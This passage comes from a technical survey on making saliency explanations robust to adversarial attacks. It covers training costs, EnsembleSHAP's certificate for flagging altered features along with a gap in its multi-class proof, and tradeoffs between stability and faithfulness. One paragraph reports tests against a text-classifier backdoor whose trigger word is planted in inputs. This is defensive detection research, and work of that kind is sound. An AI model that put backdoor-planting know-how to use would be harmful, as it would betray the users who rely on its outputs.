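Nobody yet knows why ordinary adversarial training protects Grad-CAM so well, and it may not protect other methods. Levine and colleagues found almost no benefit in tests on MNIST. Both results come from particular attacks, so neither certifies that a stronger attack would fail.

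The ordinary methods need less computation. They use seven attack steps per image during training, while the explanation-aware methods use 200 and compute a heatmap at each step. An attack on the explanation needs that many because it reaches full strength much more slowly than an attack on the prediction. On two consumer graphics cards, the ten epochs of PGD-AT would take about 15 minutes, and the 200 epochs of ATEX about 42 hours. The study trained 435 models and needed about 16,320 hours on data-centre graphics cards, which is why it covers only one explanation method and one small network.

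### Explanations that reveal altered features

When an attacker can change the predicted class, a defender can require the explanation to point to whatever the attacker altered. An explanation-preserving attacker could then no longer hide the alteration, and a dual attacker could change the heatmap but not make it point away from the alteration. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) aims to certify this property for random subspace ensembles.

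Such an ensemble shows a base model many versions of the same input. Each version keeps a random selection of $k$ of the $d$ features and masks the others. The base model classifies every version, and the class with the most votes wins. EnsembleSHAP scores each feature by how often the winning class gets the vote when that feature is visible:

$$h(x)_i = \frac{1}{d}\Pr\big[\text{vote for the winning class} \mid \text{feature } i \text{ is visible}\big]$$

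The scores add up to the winner's share of the vote. They also rank the features in the same order as the ensemble's Shapley values, which would take far longer to compute.

An alteration affects only the versions that show an altered feature. Suppose an input has 100 features, each version shows five of them, and "dog" beats "cat" by 52% to 48%. To make "cat" win by altering one feature, the attacker must switch just over 2% of all versions from "dog" to "cat". Only 5% of versions show the altered feature, so if "cat" started with 48% of the votes among them, it now has more than 88%. Among the versions that show any other given feature, only about 4% also show the altered one, so the share for "cat" can rise to about 52% at most. The altered feature therefore gets the highest score.

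The certificate gives a lower bound on how many altered features appear among the $e$ highest-scored ones. It is meant to cover every attack that changes the prediction by altering at most $T$ features. Each feature may change by any amount, so the certificate covers visible patches far outside the radii of the certificates described earlier.

The proof has a serious gap when there are more than two classes. It assumes that the new winner must gain votes, but the old winner can also lose them to a third class. Suppose the votes are 40% for "dog", 39% for "cat" and 21% for "fox", again with five of 100 features visible. An attacker alters one feature and switches 1.5% of the versions from "dog" to "fox". Now "cat" wins by 39% to 38.5% without gaining a vote, so the altered feature's score for "cat" hasn't risen. If 38% of the versions that show this feature vote for "cat", and slightly over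 39% do for every other feature, the altered feature ranks last. The condition in the printed theorem nevertheless certifies that it will be among the top ten. With two classes this gap doesn't arise, because every vote one class loses goes to the other.

All three image collections tested have at least ten classes. The rates in the next table are the average share of altered patches that the printed condition certifies, but because of the gap they are not proven guarantees. Wang and Jia divided each image into 14-by-14-pixel patches, showed the base model 5% of the patches at a time, and reported the 5% with the highest scores.

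| Image collection | Accuracy on clean images | One altered patch | Three altered patches | Five altered patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72% | 90% | 77% | 64% |
| ImageNette | 94% | 96% | 89% | 84% |
| ImageNet-100 | 70% | 86% | 74% | 63% |

"Detection" here means only that an altered patch is on the list of important ones. The list always contains 5% of the patches, even if no one has attacked the image, so the user still has to work out which of them look suspicious. The guarantee also applies only if the attack changed the prediction, and a user who sees just the altered image can't tell whether it did.

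For text, Wang and Jia tested two film-review datasets with two classes each and a news dataset with four. The certified rate rose with the number of words reported and fell with the number the attacker could alter. They also ran actual attacks, including a backdoor whose trigger word appeared three times in every text. On the IMDb film reviews, their method's five highest-scored words included 89% of the triggers on average, compared with 49% for Shapley values. They computed the Shapley values for the base model because the ensemble would have taken too much computation, so part of the difference comes from explaining a different model.

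The explanation reuses the ensemble's votes, so it adds only about 0.03 seconds per text, and the certificate takes less than half a second. Running the ensemble takes most of the computation. For each certified image, the base model had to classify 10,000 masked versions.

### The cost in faithfulness

A method that returns the same heatmap for every input is useless, but it meets all twelve definitions for any values of K, δ and ε. It also lets an attacker change the prediction without changing the explanation. To rule it out, a definition would have to require that the explanation change with the class or reveal altered features.

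Training for robustness can push a model towards this result. The explanation term in RAR's loss is at its minimum when the heatmap never changes. Hahnemann and colleagues therefore also compared each defended model's heatmaps for clean images with those of the original model. The average correlation was between 0.71 and 0.78 for the three ordinary methods but only 0.34 for CRC. This comparison can expose a constant heatmap, but it doesn't measure faithfulness, because a faithful heatmap has to change if the defended model has learned to use different features.

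For a model that stays fixed, one can calculate the least that stability costs. Let $g(x)$ be an explanation that counts as perfectly faithful, such as the exact gradient, and suppose it differs by $J$ between two inputs that the definition covers. By the triangle inequality,

$$J \le \|g(x)-h(x)\| + \|h(x)-h(x')\| + \|h(x')-g(x')\|$$

Similarity limits the middle term to ε, so the displayed explanation $h$ must differ from the faithful one by at least $(J-\varepsilon)/2$ at one of the two inputs. In the ReLU example with two features, the normalised gradient jumps by 0.77, so with ε = 0.1, any explanation that satisfies similarity there is off by at least 0.33 on one side of the kink. Under a Lipschitz limit, the error is at least 0.38 for every K, because the two inputs can be so close together that the limit allows almost no change in the explanation.

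A developer can avoid this error by training the model so that its gradient varies less, for example with the low-curvature training described earlier, though this may lower accuracy. The calculation also depends on how faithfulness is defined. Smoothing can improve both stability and faithfulness when faithfulness is measured by Yeh and colleagues' infidelity. Robustness therefore doesn't always reduce faithfulness, but it must do so when the explanation is required to vary less than the faithful one.

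The opposite problem is that measured stability can improve without the explanations losing any information or becoming any more useful. The two normalised gradients in the ReLU example are (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). Adding 10 to every score gives (10, 11) and (10.71, 10.71), which are only 0.05 apart after normalisation. Anyone can subtract the 10 and recover the same two conflicting explanations. Adding a large enough number would bring the distance below any positive ε. Rank correlation and top-k overlap are unaffected, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the order of the scores.
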